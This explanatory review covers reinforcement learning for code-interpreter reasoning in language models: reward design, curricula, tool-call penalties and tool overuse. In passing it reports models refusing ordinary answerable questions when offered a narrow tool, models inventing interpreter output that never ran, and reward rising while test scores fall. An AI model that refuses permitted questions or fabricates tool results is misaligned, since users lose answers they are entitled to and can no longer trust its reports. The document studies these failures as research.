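In a group of five answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is 6% when each answer has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, and 77% when p = 0.05. Such groups contribute no information about correctness, though they may still contribute a less useful signal about format. If all five answers are wrong and one breaks the format, the rewards differ by only 0.2, but dividing by the standard deviation would make this difference as large as one caused by correctness.

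Both versions explain why the hardest tasks contributed almost nothing, but they don't fully explain the fall from 27.4 to 3.3 points because they describe one question at a time. Learning one task may also interfere with another, and the gain from training on a single task varies by task.

### Practising first on questions of middling difficulty

Chen and colleagues' remedy was to order the training questions by how much the model could learn from them.

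1. The fine-tuned model answers every question 20 times. It makes five attempts in text, five in code, five with a free choice and five under the CodeSteer arrangement, with a copy of itself as the adviser.

2. If a share p of the 20 answers is right, the question's improvement potential is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when half are right and 0 when all or none are.

3. The researchers sort the questions by potential and divide them into four equal groups. The top group has potentials of at least 0.64, which means success rates between 20% and 80%. The bottom group contains the questions with at most one right answer in 20, or at most one wrong.

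4. GRPO runs for 150 steps on the top group, then adds the next group for another 150 steps, and so on until the fourth stage includes every question.

Mixing text and code attempts in step 1 favours questions where the choice between them matters. For example, if all five text attempts at a question fail, all five code attempts succeed, and half of the other ten succeed, the success rate p is 0.5 and the question goes to the front.

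The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the 37 test tasks. "Ordered by difficulty" is a comparison run that also used stages but sorted the questions by how hard they were.

| Model size | Text only, no training | Examples only | Examples and plain GRPO | GRPO ordered by difficulty | GRPO ordered by potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.3 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| 7 billion | 32.2 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 66.6 |
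| 14 billion | 44.1 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

The largest model's score rose from 44.1% to 72.4%. Fine-tuning on examples added 16 points and reinforcement learning added 12, of which plain GRPO provided fewer than four. The trained model slightly outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, which reached 58.6% with text alone and 70.9% with Code Interpreter.

The newer Qwen3-14B scored 62.4% in text with none of this training, so the same recipe would probably add less to current models. The test tasks came from the same three collections as the training tasks, but the trained 14-billion-parameter model also improved on other material. It scored 42.0% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in text, and 50.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 40.1%.

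Most of the improvement came in the first two stages. Adding the bottom group in the fourth stage helped little, as the derivation predicts. A second full round of training, with potentials measured again, did not raise the test score. In the first stage of that round, the reward rose while the test score fell, a sign that the model was overfitting to a small group of questions. Replacing GRPO with PPO or REINFORCE++ made little difference.

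### Self-checking, cost and the tasks that stayed near zero

During GRPO, the models began to write programs that checked their own answers. On one Blocksworld problem, the 14-billion-parameter model first wrote a simple search, which hit the 60-second limit. It switched to a more efficient search algorithm and found a list of moves. It then wrote a third program that carried out the moves and confirmed that they produced the required stacks.

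Checking suits such problems because simulating a list of moves is much easier than finding one. Chen and colleagues report that the share of answers with a code-based check, as judged by GPT-4o, rose substantially. Checking was not rewarded directly, so the habit presumably spread because attempts with a check were right more often. But reinforcement learning may not have created the habit from nothing, because the researchers had deliberately included many examples in which GPT-4o refined its code or changed its approach over several turns.

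Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at each question, each attempt may run several scripts, and expensive GPUs sit idle while a slow script finishes. Chen and colleagues moved the scripts to separate machines with ordinary processors. This cut the training time for their largest model from about 4,500 GPU hours to about 1,845, or nearly five days on 16 GPUs. They report a saving of 39%, but these figures give 59%.

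Some tasks still had scores at or near zero after all four stages. If a model never solves a question, GRPO has no correct attempt to reinforce. For the same reason, fine-tuning has to come first here. When Chen and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model barely improved, even with the questions ordered by potential.

Bai, Min and colleagues tested this limit in mathematics in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (AAAI 2026). They compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without reinforcement learning, each working in text or with code, and measured how often at least one of k attempts at an AIME problem was right. Code clearly raised this rate and extended the range of problems the model could solve. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed on the first try or within a few attempts, but with enough attempts the versions without it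 did as well or better.

### ReTool and ToRL

Two projects from early 2025 applied reinforcement learning with code to competition mathematics, one after fine-tuning on examples and one without that step. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. They had a model replace the hand calculations in written solutions with code and its output. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 model on the results, then applied PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They gave no extra reward for code that ran, to avoid teaching the model to write useless programs for the reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 runs for the models they trained.

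| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning in text, 1,080 steps | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples with code only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with code, 400 steps | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 26 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025 to the scores reached by training on the examples. The version with code started reinforcement learning at 40.9%, about where the text version finished, so the difference between their final scores reflects the examples as well as the tool.

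Feng and colleagues also found that by the end of training, about 98% of the model's answers contained code. The programs were nearly five times as long as before, and the first program came earlier in the answer. The average answer still shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because code replaced long calculations in text.

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math base models, without first training them on examples. It reports that its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with at most one tool call per problem, compared with 47.4% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model when it could run code. On AIME 2024, the trained model scored 43.3%, or 13 of the 30 problems. Bai and colleagues later tested it with 16 attempts per problem and got an average of 37.9%. Averaging over several attempts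 gives a steadier figure because each of the 30 problems is worth more than three percentage points.

R1-Code-Interpreter needed examples of tool use but ToRL did not, probably because their starting models differed in how often they succeeded with code. ToRL's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math, had seen a lot of code in its earlier training. When Bai and colleagues trained the same base model, they found that from the early stages, more than 85% of its answers used code. Reinforcement learning therefore had plenty of successful programs to reinforce. *Agentic RL Scaling Law* likewise reports that base models learned to write and run Python for mathematics from outcome rewards alone, without examples of tool use.

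The models trained in ReTool and ToRL showed signs of self-correction. In one case, the ReTool model's program crashed because it had not loaded NumPy, a standard numerical library. The model read the error message, wrote "Oops, forgot to import numpy", and produced a working version. Feng and colleagues note that they had not trained the model on examples of fixing code.

Successful repairs of this kind may account for only a small part of the benefit. Bai and colleagues examined 345 correct answers from the model they had trained. At least one program had failed in 39.4% of them, but the model recovered and ended with a program that ran in only about 5% of the 345. In about a third of the 345, the last program failed, so the model must have relied on earlier results or its own reasoning.

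### Why training becomes unstable

Reinforcement learning with tools sometimes collapses. The reward drops suddenly, the updates become very large, or answers swing between very short and very long. The TRICE models collapsed when training started from the wrong version of the fine-tuned model. Bai and colleagues identify three further causes and propose a remedy for each.

- **Unclear markers.** In the usual setup, the software ran a program when the model wrote the marker that opens an output block. If the model finished its code without writing that marker, the attempt ended early. Bai and colleagues ran the code as soon as the software found both the opening and closing markers of a code block.
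- **Unfamiliar text.** Interpreter output looks different from anything the model would write, and the differences accumulate as it makes more calls. The remedy is output masking.
- **A fixed number of calls.** A model that always has the same allowance may settle early on one routine. Bai and colleagues raised the limit from two calls to four in the course of training.

They illustrate the third problem with a question that asks how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. When the model makes too few calls, it uses code to count the 466 numbers divisible by either, then has to count those divisible by both without code. It gets 65 instead of 66 and answers 401 instead of 400. When it makes too many calls, it continues after it has the counts it needs and answers with an irrelevant one.

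They measured the effect of each remedy by retraining the model without it. The table shows accuracy in percent. OlymMATH is a set of Olympiad-level problems.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three remedies | 86.4 | 42.3 | 31.6 |
| Without the exact markers | 84.1 | 40.2 | 30.4 |
| Without output masking | 84.0 | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Two calls throughout | 83.1 | 38.8 | 29.4 |
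| Four calls throughout | 84.8 | 40.7 | 30.6 |

Every change lowered every score, but only by one to four points, and none of the final scores looks like the result of a collapse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the remedies improve accuracy than that they prevent collapse.

### Branching attempts

Reinforcement learning can't favour good tool calls if the model never makes any, which can happen with reasoning models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, applied ToRL's method to two Qwen3 reasoning models, and neither made any tool calls while thinking. Their long reasoning came from training on text, and a prompt that offered code did not change how they reasoned.

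Their method, DART, inserts the calls during training.

1. The model makes two ordinary attempts at a question.

2. The software looks for places where a clause has just ended and the model was most uncertain about the next token. It ignores the last fifth of each attempt, where the model is usually just stating its answer.

3. At one of these places, the software inserts a short hint that ends by opening a code block. It prefers combinations of place and hint that the model itself finds likely.

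4. The model writes the code, reads the output and continues to an answer. It does this twice from the same place.

5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has three such forks, which gives eight attempts in the shape of a tree.

The tree also allows finer credit than GRPO. Let r(s) be the share of correct answers among all the attempts that pass through a segment s. The segment's advantage is

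A(s) = [r(s) − r(root)] + [r(s) − r(parent)],

where the root stands for the whole tree and the parent is the segment from which s branches off.

For example, suppose both ordinary attempts are wrong, but two new branches with code fork off the second attempt and both reach the right answer. Half of the four attempts are correct, so r(root) is 0.5. Three attempts share the start of the second one, and two of those are right, so r at the fork is 0.67. Each code branch has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.67) = 0.83, while the original text after the fork has (0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.67) = −1.17. The shared start has an advantage of 0.33 because it led to right answers more often than average. GRPO would have penalised that start in the failed attempt, along with everything after it.

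On AIME 2024, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters scored 52.2% before training, 69.2% after text-only reinforcement learning, and 73.5% after training with DART. The DART-trained model no longer needed hints and made about 11 calls per answer. When trained on the same trees with GRPO's uniform credit, the model scored 70.6% and made about seven calls per answer. Forking at random places lowered the score to 66.8%, below the result for text-only reinforcement learning.

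The advantage is small and not universal. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Lin and Xu's method, which adds a reward for using code early, did slightly better than DART on AIME 2024 and 3.5 points better on AIME 2025. However, Li and colleagues found that this reward often led to empty calls, such as a program with a single print statement. They also capped answers at 16,384 tokens, which probably favours methods that use code, because code saves tokens.

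### Separating writing code from running it

In most systems, the software runs a program as soon as the model closes the code block. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this interrupts the model when it has only defined a function or variable and doesn't yet need a result. The interpreter then returns nothing, and the model may invent an output and continue from it. Unexpected returns interrupted 4.98% of a sample of Qwen3-8B's answers and led to wrong answers.

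The model could write several pieces of code with reasoning in between, and the pieces ran together only when it wrote a separate marker. Interruptions fell to 0.68%. The model also used code more for intermediate steps and less for redundant checks at the end.

Their second change affects how the model learns when to write that marker. A language model picks the marker from the same probability distribution as any other token. Wang and colleagues added a term to the GRPO objective so that, without a second model, training works roughly as if the model first decided whether to run the code and then, if not, chose which token to write next.

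They tested both changes on Qwen3 models with their long thinking phase turned off. Compared with SimpleTIR, an earlier method that runs code immediately, delaying execution raised Qwen3-8B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 62.0% to 63.8%. The extra term raised it to 66.3%. The final method beat the best alternative by 1.9 to 2.5 points on models of three sizes. But with DAPO, another variant of GRPO, delaying execution lowered the smallest model's average from 44.8% to 41.6%.

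### Habits of models that reason well with code

Self-checking spread in training without direct reward, so researchers have also asked whether teaching such habits beforehand would help. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues first looked for habits that distinguish strong models from weak ones. They gave SymBench to three models of similar size and had a larger model label the behaviour in each answer. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%.

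Qwen3-8B checked its results in at least 96% of its answers and worked backwards from the goal equally often. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44% of answers, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama. All three models regularly broke problems into smaller parts. Three models are too few to show that these behaviors cause success, since Qwen3-8B is better in many other ways.

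Payoungkhamdee and colleagues ran a more direct test by fine-tuning models on either ReTool's examples or versions that Claude had rewritten to show more of these habits. They then applied the same reinforcement learning, but with GRPO instead of PPO. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary examples, then reinforcement learning | Rewritten examples, then reinforcement learning |
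|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

After reinforcement learning, as after fine-tuning alone, the rewritten examples helped both Qwen2.5 models but hurt Qwen3-8B. The gap for Qwen3-8B grew slightly, to 8.4 points. Qwen3-8B showed the intended habits when tested, so its lower score wasn't due to a failure to learn them.

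Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Both sets of examples made Qwen3-8B's answers much shorter. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on rewritten examples used words such as "wait" and "check", which tend to mark points where a model reconsiders, less often than the version trained on ordinary ones. When they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet been trained extensively in reasoning, the average was about 7% higher with the rewritten examples than with the ordinary ones.

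## Can training stop needless calls without losing the useful ones?

Training can remove more than half of a model's tool calls with little change in average accuracy, at least in mathematics. Removing only the needless calls is harder, because a penalty on calls also discourages useful ones.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only a correct final answer, so two correct attempts earn the same reward even if one made no calls and the other made ten. Under the rule given earlier, a call is worth making if the gain in accuracy outweighs the time and computation the call uses. A reward for correctness alone gives no weight to time and computation. Training therefore favours any call that makes a right answer more likely, even by one in ten thousand, and does nothing to discourage calls that make no difference.

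### How calls multiply during training

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, published in April 2026, repeated ReTool's training on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tracked how often they called the tool on AIME problems during reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2 tool calls per problem to 6.8.

Some of the extra calls were probably useful. To estimate how many calls the problems justified, the researchers ran the models from before reinforcement learning 1,024 times on each problem and recorded the most calls used in any correct answer. The trained models made more calls than the average of these maximums. This suggests waste but doesn't prove it, since a trained model may solve problems by longer methods that the earlier version never managed.

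The study also reports that calls rose 65% during training. That figure matches a comparison between different models, in which four models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls per easy question and six general open-weight models averaged 0.86. ReTool-32B accounts for the whole difference, because it averaged 3.09 calls and the other three trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.87. The training curves are therefore better evidence of how training affects the number of calls.

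### Does a tool lower accuracy on easy questions?

The same study tested 16 models on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. The researchers called a question simple for that model if at least half of the answers were right, and complex otherwise. The model then answered each question eight more times with a Python interpreter it could use or ignore.

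The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the models. The two columns for all questions are calculated from the study's scores and its counts of simple and complex questions.

| Model | Simple, no tool | Simple, with tool | Complex, no tool | Complex, with tool | All, no tool | All, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
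| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 | 96.9 | 19.3 | 52.7 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 | 91.8 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 96.1 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 64.2 | 21.9 | 17.6 | 84.6 | 59.3 |

The researchers conclude that tools help on complex questions and should be avoided on simple ones. But they used the same eight answers to sort the questions and to calculate the scores without tools, which alone would produce part of the pattern. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without a tool. Whether a question counts as simple or complex then depends only on the model's luck in the first eight attempts. Across many questions, the simple group would average 61% in those attempts and the complex group 31%. Both would return to 50% in the next eight attempts,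 so a useless tool would appear to lower scores by 11 points on simple questions and raise them by 19 on complex ones.

The researchers could remove this error by sorting the questions by one set of answers without tools and taking the scores from a second, fresh set. The simple group's score without tools would then fall somewhat and the complex group's would rise, while the expected average over all questions would stay the same.

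That last fact limits how much selection can explain. GPT-5.2 had 59 complex questions and 1,260 simple ones. Even if selection caused its entire rise on the complex questions, the matching correction would lower its score on the simple ones by only 0.3 points, while the observed drop was 4.3. Most of GPT-5.2's loss on simple questions would therefore remain in a fresh sample, though its gain on complex ones might not. Gemini 3 Pro's gain on complex questions, from 12% to 63%, is far too large to be due to chance.

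Looking at all questions together avoids the problem. The study gives the necessary counts for 15 models, and 13 of them did worse overall with the tool. One of the two exceptions, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored only 36% without tools, which is so low for grade-school problems that the test probably failed to record its answers correctly. The other, SimpleTIR-7B, was trained with a method that discards attempts containing steps with neither useful code nor an answer.

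Having the tool lowered most models' accuracy in this test, but the evidence doesn't show that tools are harmful on easy questions in general. The TRICE models, which were trained extensively with Python, did better with it on every benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy probably dropped mainly because it used the tool badly.

### Offering a tool can be enough

A model may lose accuracy even when it doesn't call the tool. GPT-5.2 averaged only one call per ten attempts at simple questions, so if calls alone caused its 4.3-point drop in accuracy, more than 40% of the attempts with a call must have failed.

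Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this effect directly in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory and paired each with a tool for a related purpose. For example, they asked for the indefinite integral of x² and offered a tool that evaluates definite integrals. Six models answered each question with and without the tool. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows accuracy with a short added instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit which questions the model may answer.

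| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool offered | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

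Average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The comparison includes every question, so selection can't explain the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often refused to answer. With no tool, it correctly named the anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it said it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B usually called the tool, even though the tool couldn't answer the question.

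The instruction raised the average to 88.0%, but it also led GPT-OSS-20B to skip some useful calls. On questions that required the tool, that model's rate of use fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Llama 3.3 70B improved even on those questions, from 35.0% to 87.2%.

These tools were all narrow. A code interpreter can do many things, so a model is less likely to treat the interpreter as a limit on which questions it may answer. The loss may be smaller with code, but the GSM8K results suggest that there is sometimes still a loss.

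### Charging for each call

The simplest way to discourage needless calls is an economy reward, which subtracts a charge for each one:

reward = c − λn,

where c is the reward for the answer, n is the number of calls, and λ is the charge per call.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, each call subtracts λ, and a problem takes three calls to solve. With λ = 0.05, a correct answer by code earns 0.85. With λ = 0.4, it earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, less than the 0 for a wrong answer without code, so training would teach the model to give the wrong answer. To prevent this, the largest possible total penalty must be smaller than the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

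*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* meets this condition. It gives a correct answer a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer −1. A correct answer that uses the maximum of 16 calls still gets 0.2.

Even so, the penalty for calls can remove useful ones. Suppose four calls always lead to the right answer, for a reward of 0.8. A model that works in text instead and is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.8 when p exceeds 0.9. If the model is right 95% of the time in text, training pushes it to give up code, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

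In practice, the losses were small. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with average calls per question in brackets.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, with charge | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| 32B, correctness only | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| 32B, with charge | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

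The study reports that calls fell by an average of 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for the larger one. The smaller model's score on AIME 2024 dropped by about four points, or ten fewer correct answers in 240 attempts, which could be chance. The penalty for calls was added to models that had already finished training with the correctness reward, so the extra training may have hidden some of the accuracy lost to the penalty.

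### When economy takes over

An earlier method, *OTC* (Optimal Tool Calls), compares attempts with each other. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that each model needs some minimum number of calls for each question. They multiply the correctness score by a measure of how sparingly the attempt uses calls, so the correct attempt with the fewest calls gets the highest reward. In tests with web search and code, they report up to 73.1% fewer calls at comparable accuracy.

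They also report a large rise in "tool productivity", which a later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, defines as correct answers divided by total calls. This measure can improve while a model becomes less accurate. For example, productivity rises from 0.9 to 3 if a model goes from 90 correct answers and 100 calls to 60 correct answers and 20 calls. In one comparison on AIME 2025, a small model trained with OTC had 80% higher productivity than one trained with ToRL's method, but its accuracy was 20.0% rather than 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

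That comparison comes from *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026), which also describes a problem with using GRPO to reward fewer calls. Suppose all five attempts at a problem are correct and make 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 calls, with a penalty of 0.05 per call. The rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.58, 0, 0, 0 and −1.58. Training therefore makes the attempt with two calls less likely, even though it was correct.

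Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because a penalty of 0.0001 gives the same advantages after the division. If the attempt without calls was a lucky guess at a long multiplication, training reinforces it more than any other attempt.

AdaTIR calculates separate advantages for correctness and for making few calls, and limits the second so that it can't outweigh the first. When all attempts are correct, the second can still count, up to a small fixed limit. The method penalizes calls only in correct attempts, and only on questions where more than 20% of the group's attempts succeed. Compared with plain GRPO, it cut the calls of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K from 0.83 per question to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, the model still made 1.45 calls per question, down from 2.02, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC 2023, an easier competition,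 accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

The reductions were thus largest where the model needed code least. When Fang and Sun switched the tool off, the AdaTIR model also scored 4.8 points higher than the GRPO model on AIME 2024, so it had apparently become better at solving problems in text.

In the worst case, a model stops calling tools altogether. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model moved towards this during training with a conventional reward for making fewer calls. They argue that one risk is that methods such as OTC measure each attempt against whichever correct attempt in the group used the fewest calls, so the standard tightens as the model makes fewer calls.

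Their own method sets a budget for each task before training. Another model estimates it by reducing a known successful solution to its essential steps. The reward is

V × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))],

where V is 1 for a success and less than ⅓ for a failure. The cost u is mainly the number of calls divided by the budget, and γ sets how strongly cost matters. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A success therefore always earns at least 0.5 and a failure always less, however few calls it made. The method also adds a known successful solution to each group, so the group never consists only of attempts without calls.

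All three models that Ye and colleagues trained this way still called tools. On new questions of a kind included in the training data, the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters made fewer calls and succeeded at least as often as before, but the one with 9 billion succeeded less often. Most of these tasks required web search, and Python was one of four tools, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to exact computation.

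### Learning from examples and preferences

Researchers have also tried to reduce needless calls by training models on examples. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o divide questions into steps, mark whether each step needed a tool, and give a reason for each decision. Smaller models then learned to reproduce the results.

On GSM8K, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's calls from 2.53 per question to 0.76 and left its accuracy at 83%. The share of all questions on which the model used a tool but could have answered without one fell from 66% to 38%. On harder competition problems, that share stayed at about 35%. For example, the trained models still ran code to work out 30 × 40 / 2. Training also lowered the larger Mistral Small's accuracy on these problems from 76.0% to 69.8%. A likely weakness is that GPT-4o marked the steps once for all the models, although the models differ in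 what they can do without help.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* instead trained each model on its own attempts. The researchers paired correct answers that used at most one call with answers to the same question that used many. They then applied direct preference optimization, the method also used for CodeSteer, to train the model to prefer the answers with fewer calls. This training cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8%, but Qwen3-8B's by only 22.7%.

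The test set for the 82.8% figure was almost entirely GSM8K questions. In separate tests, ReTool-32B's calls fell by 80% on GSM8K, 61% on AIME 2024 and 19% on AIME 2025. Its accuracy rose on all three. On GSM8K it rose from 87.3% to 94.2%, close to the 94.9% it had scored without a tool, so preference training may have mostly undone the harm from needless calls. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by ten points on AIME 2024 and rose by nearly seven on AIME 2025, so the effect on hard problems is unclear.

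### Using the model's internal state

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and controls its decisions from outside. Sun and colleagues did this by letting their probe choose the first sentence of the response. Averaged over six models, this lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on easy tasks and 0.8 on hard ones. Instructing the models to use tools sparingly lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones, and saved slightly fewer calls.

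They also compared the probe with other methods on Qwen3-4B. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on direct answers where it had succeeded without a tool and on tool calls where it had failed. For self-assessment, they asked the model whether it could manage without tools and used the probability of "no" to decide whether to call a tool.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
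| Model decides | 89.2 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning on 900 examples | 91.3 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | 90.0 | 1.00 |
| Self-assessment | 87.1 | 0.76 |
| Probe, cautious setting | 90.4 | 0.76 |
| Probe, stricter setting | 88.5 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning slightly improved the answers but did not reduce the number of calls. The probe reduced calls with little loss of accuracy, and a single threshold controls how many it removes. A threshold that is too strict also removes useful calls. At the strictest setting tested, Qwen3-4B made 0.29 calls per task and its accuracy fell to 74.7%.

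The probe can also add calls a model would have missed. On tasks that require three linked steps, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's calls by 82% and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%. But on single-step tasks, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 69.7%, partly because that model often ignored the sentence the probe had chosen.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probe only detects how hard a task looks. They trained a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own results. At a similar number of calls, accuracy was 82.2% with the second probe and 84.8% with the original. The model's own results seem to add some information, but the second probe was also trained on a third fewer examples, none of them of medium difficulty. Both probes need access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't give to users of their commercial models.

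## Why can a program that runs without error still mislead?

An interpreter returns an error message only when it can't carry out an instruction. If a program counts the letters of a miscopied string, or counts them by a rule the user didn't mean, it runs normally and prints a number that looks like a correct one. The mistake is in the program the model wrote, so running it exactly doesn't fix it.

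### Copying the input

To count the letters in a string, a model often has to copy the string into its script. This is safe for a word like "strawberry" but riskier for longer strings. If the model drops five letters from a 300-letter string, Python's `len` function returns 295 without raising an error.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked four leading models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters, with 50 strings of each kind at each length. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on strings made of long runs of the same letter and on strings of one repeated letter. Given 300 copies of a letter, Qwen3.5 with its thinking turned off wrote far too many in one case, stopped too early in another and returned nothing in a third. Across all lengths, it returned nothing for 69 of the 250 strings of one repeated letter, but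 always returned something for random strings.

The likely reason is the way models copy. A model tends to search the original for the last few characters it wrote, then write whatever comes next. This works in a random string because a short stretch of letters usually occurs only once. In a long run of b's, every place looks the same, so the model can't tell from matching how many are left. One OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 identical tokens, so the model has to write exactly 75 and stop.

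Guo and colleagues prove that for one class of transformers, once a run of identical tokens is long enough, adding another makes no difference to the next prediction. Such a model either makes a mistake before the end of the copy or never stops. The class doesn't include models with rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent token order, but small models with that encoding had the same trouble. Near the longest length they were trained on, they copied 97% of random strings correctly, 81% of strings with long runs and 26% of single-letter strings. A two-layer model with a modified encoding copied all three kinds perfectly at that length, so better designs may eventually remove the problem.

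In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to writing a script. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements and asked for the same numbers as a Python list. An answer counted as correct only if every number matched. All five models got worse as the lists grew. In this test and two others with strings built from two symbols, accuracy on the longer inputs often fell well below 50%.

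These measurements were unusually hard to copy because each list repeated a cycle of two to ten values, as a recording of a regular wave might. Three of the models also had their thinking turned off or set to low. In another test, Wen and colleagues repeated a short block to make sequences of up to 1,000 symbols and changed some symbols at random. The models copied more accurately when more symbols were changed, because less repetition remained. A list of a company's sales would probably cause fewer errors than these measurements did.

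Models also miscopy text when they write ordinary prose. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about software in healthcare and supports each with a quotation from a web page. The model spliced together 6 in 100 quotations instead of copying them verbatim when it reported one fact at a time, and 15 in 100 when it reported four to seven at once. The system therefore checks every quotation against the page by string matching. The same check would catch a miscopied string in a script, if the software still has the original.

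These tests measured only copying into an answer. Copying into a script works the same way, so the risk is probably similar.

A program that reads its data from a file or an existing variable avoids the problem:

```python
text = open("letter.txt").read()
print(text.count("r"))
```

The model writes only the file's name, however long the text is. Programmers call this passing by reference. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) builds an agent system around the idea, and the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues also rely on it.

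Models don't always take advantage of being able to run code. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on long editing jobs, with and without tools for handling files and running code. Models with the tools tended to write out whole files rather than change them with code, and their results were no better. The best model, GPT-5.4, damaged the documents about 3% more with tools than without.

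### Code that answers a different question

A model can copy the data perfectly and still choose an operation that doesn't match what the user meant. Each program in the table runs without error.

| Question | Code | Output | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does "aa" occur in "aaaa"? | `"aaaa".count("aa")` | 2 | 3, if matches may overlap |
| How many letters are in "ice cream"? | `len("ice cream")` | 9 | 8, without the space |
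| How many characters are in "é"? | `len("é")` | 1 or 2 | 1, as a reader sees it |
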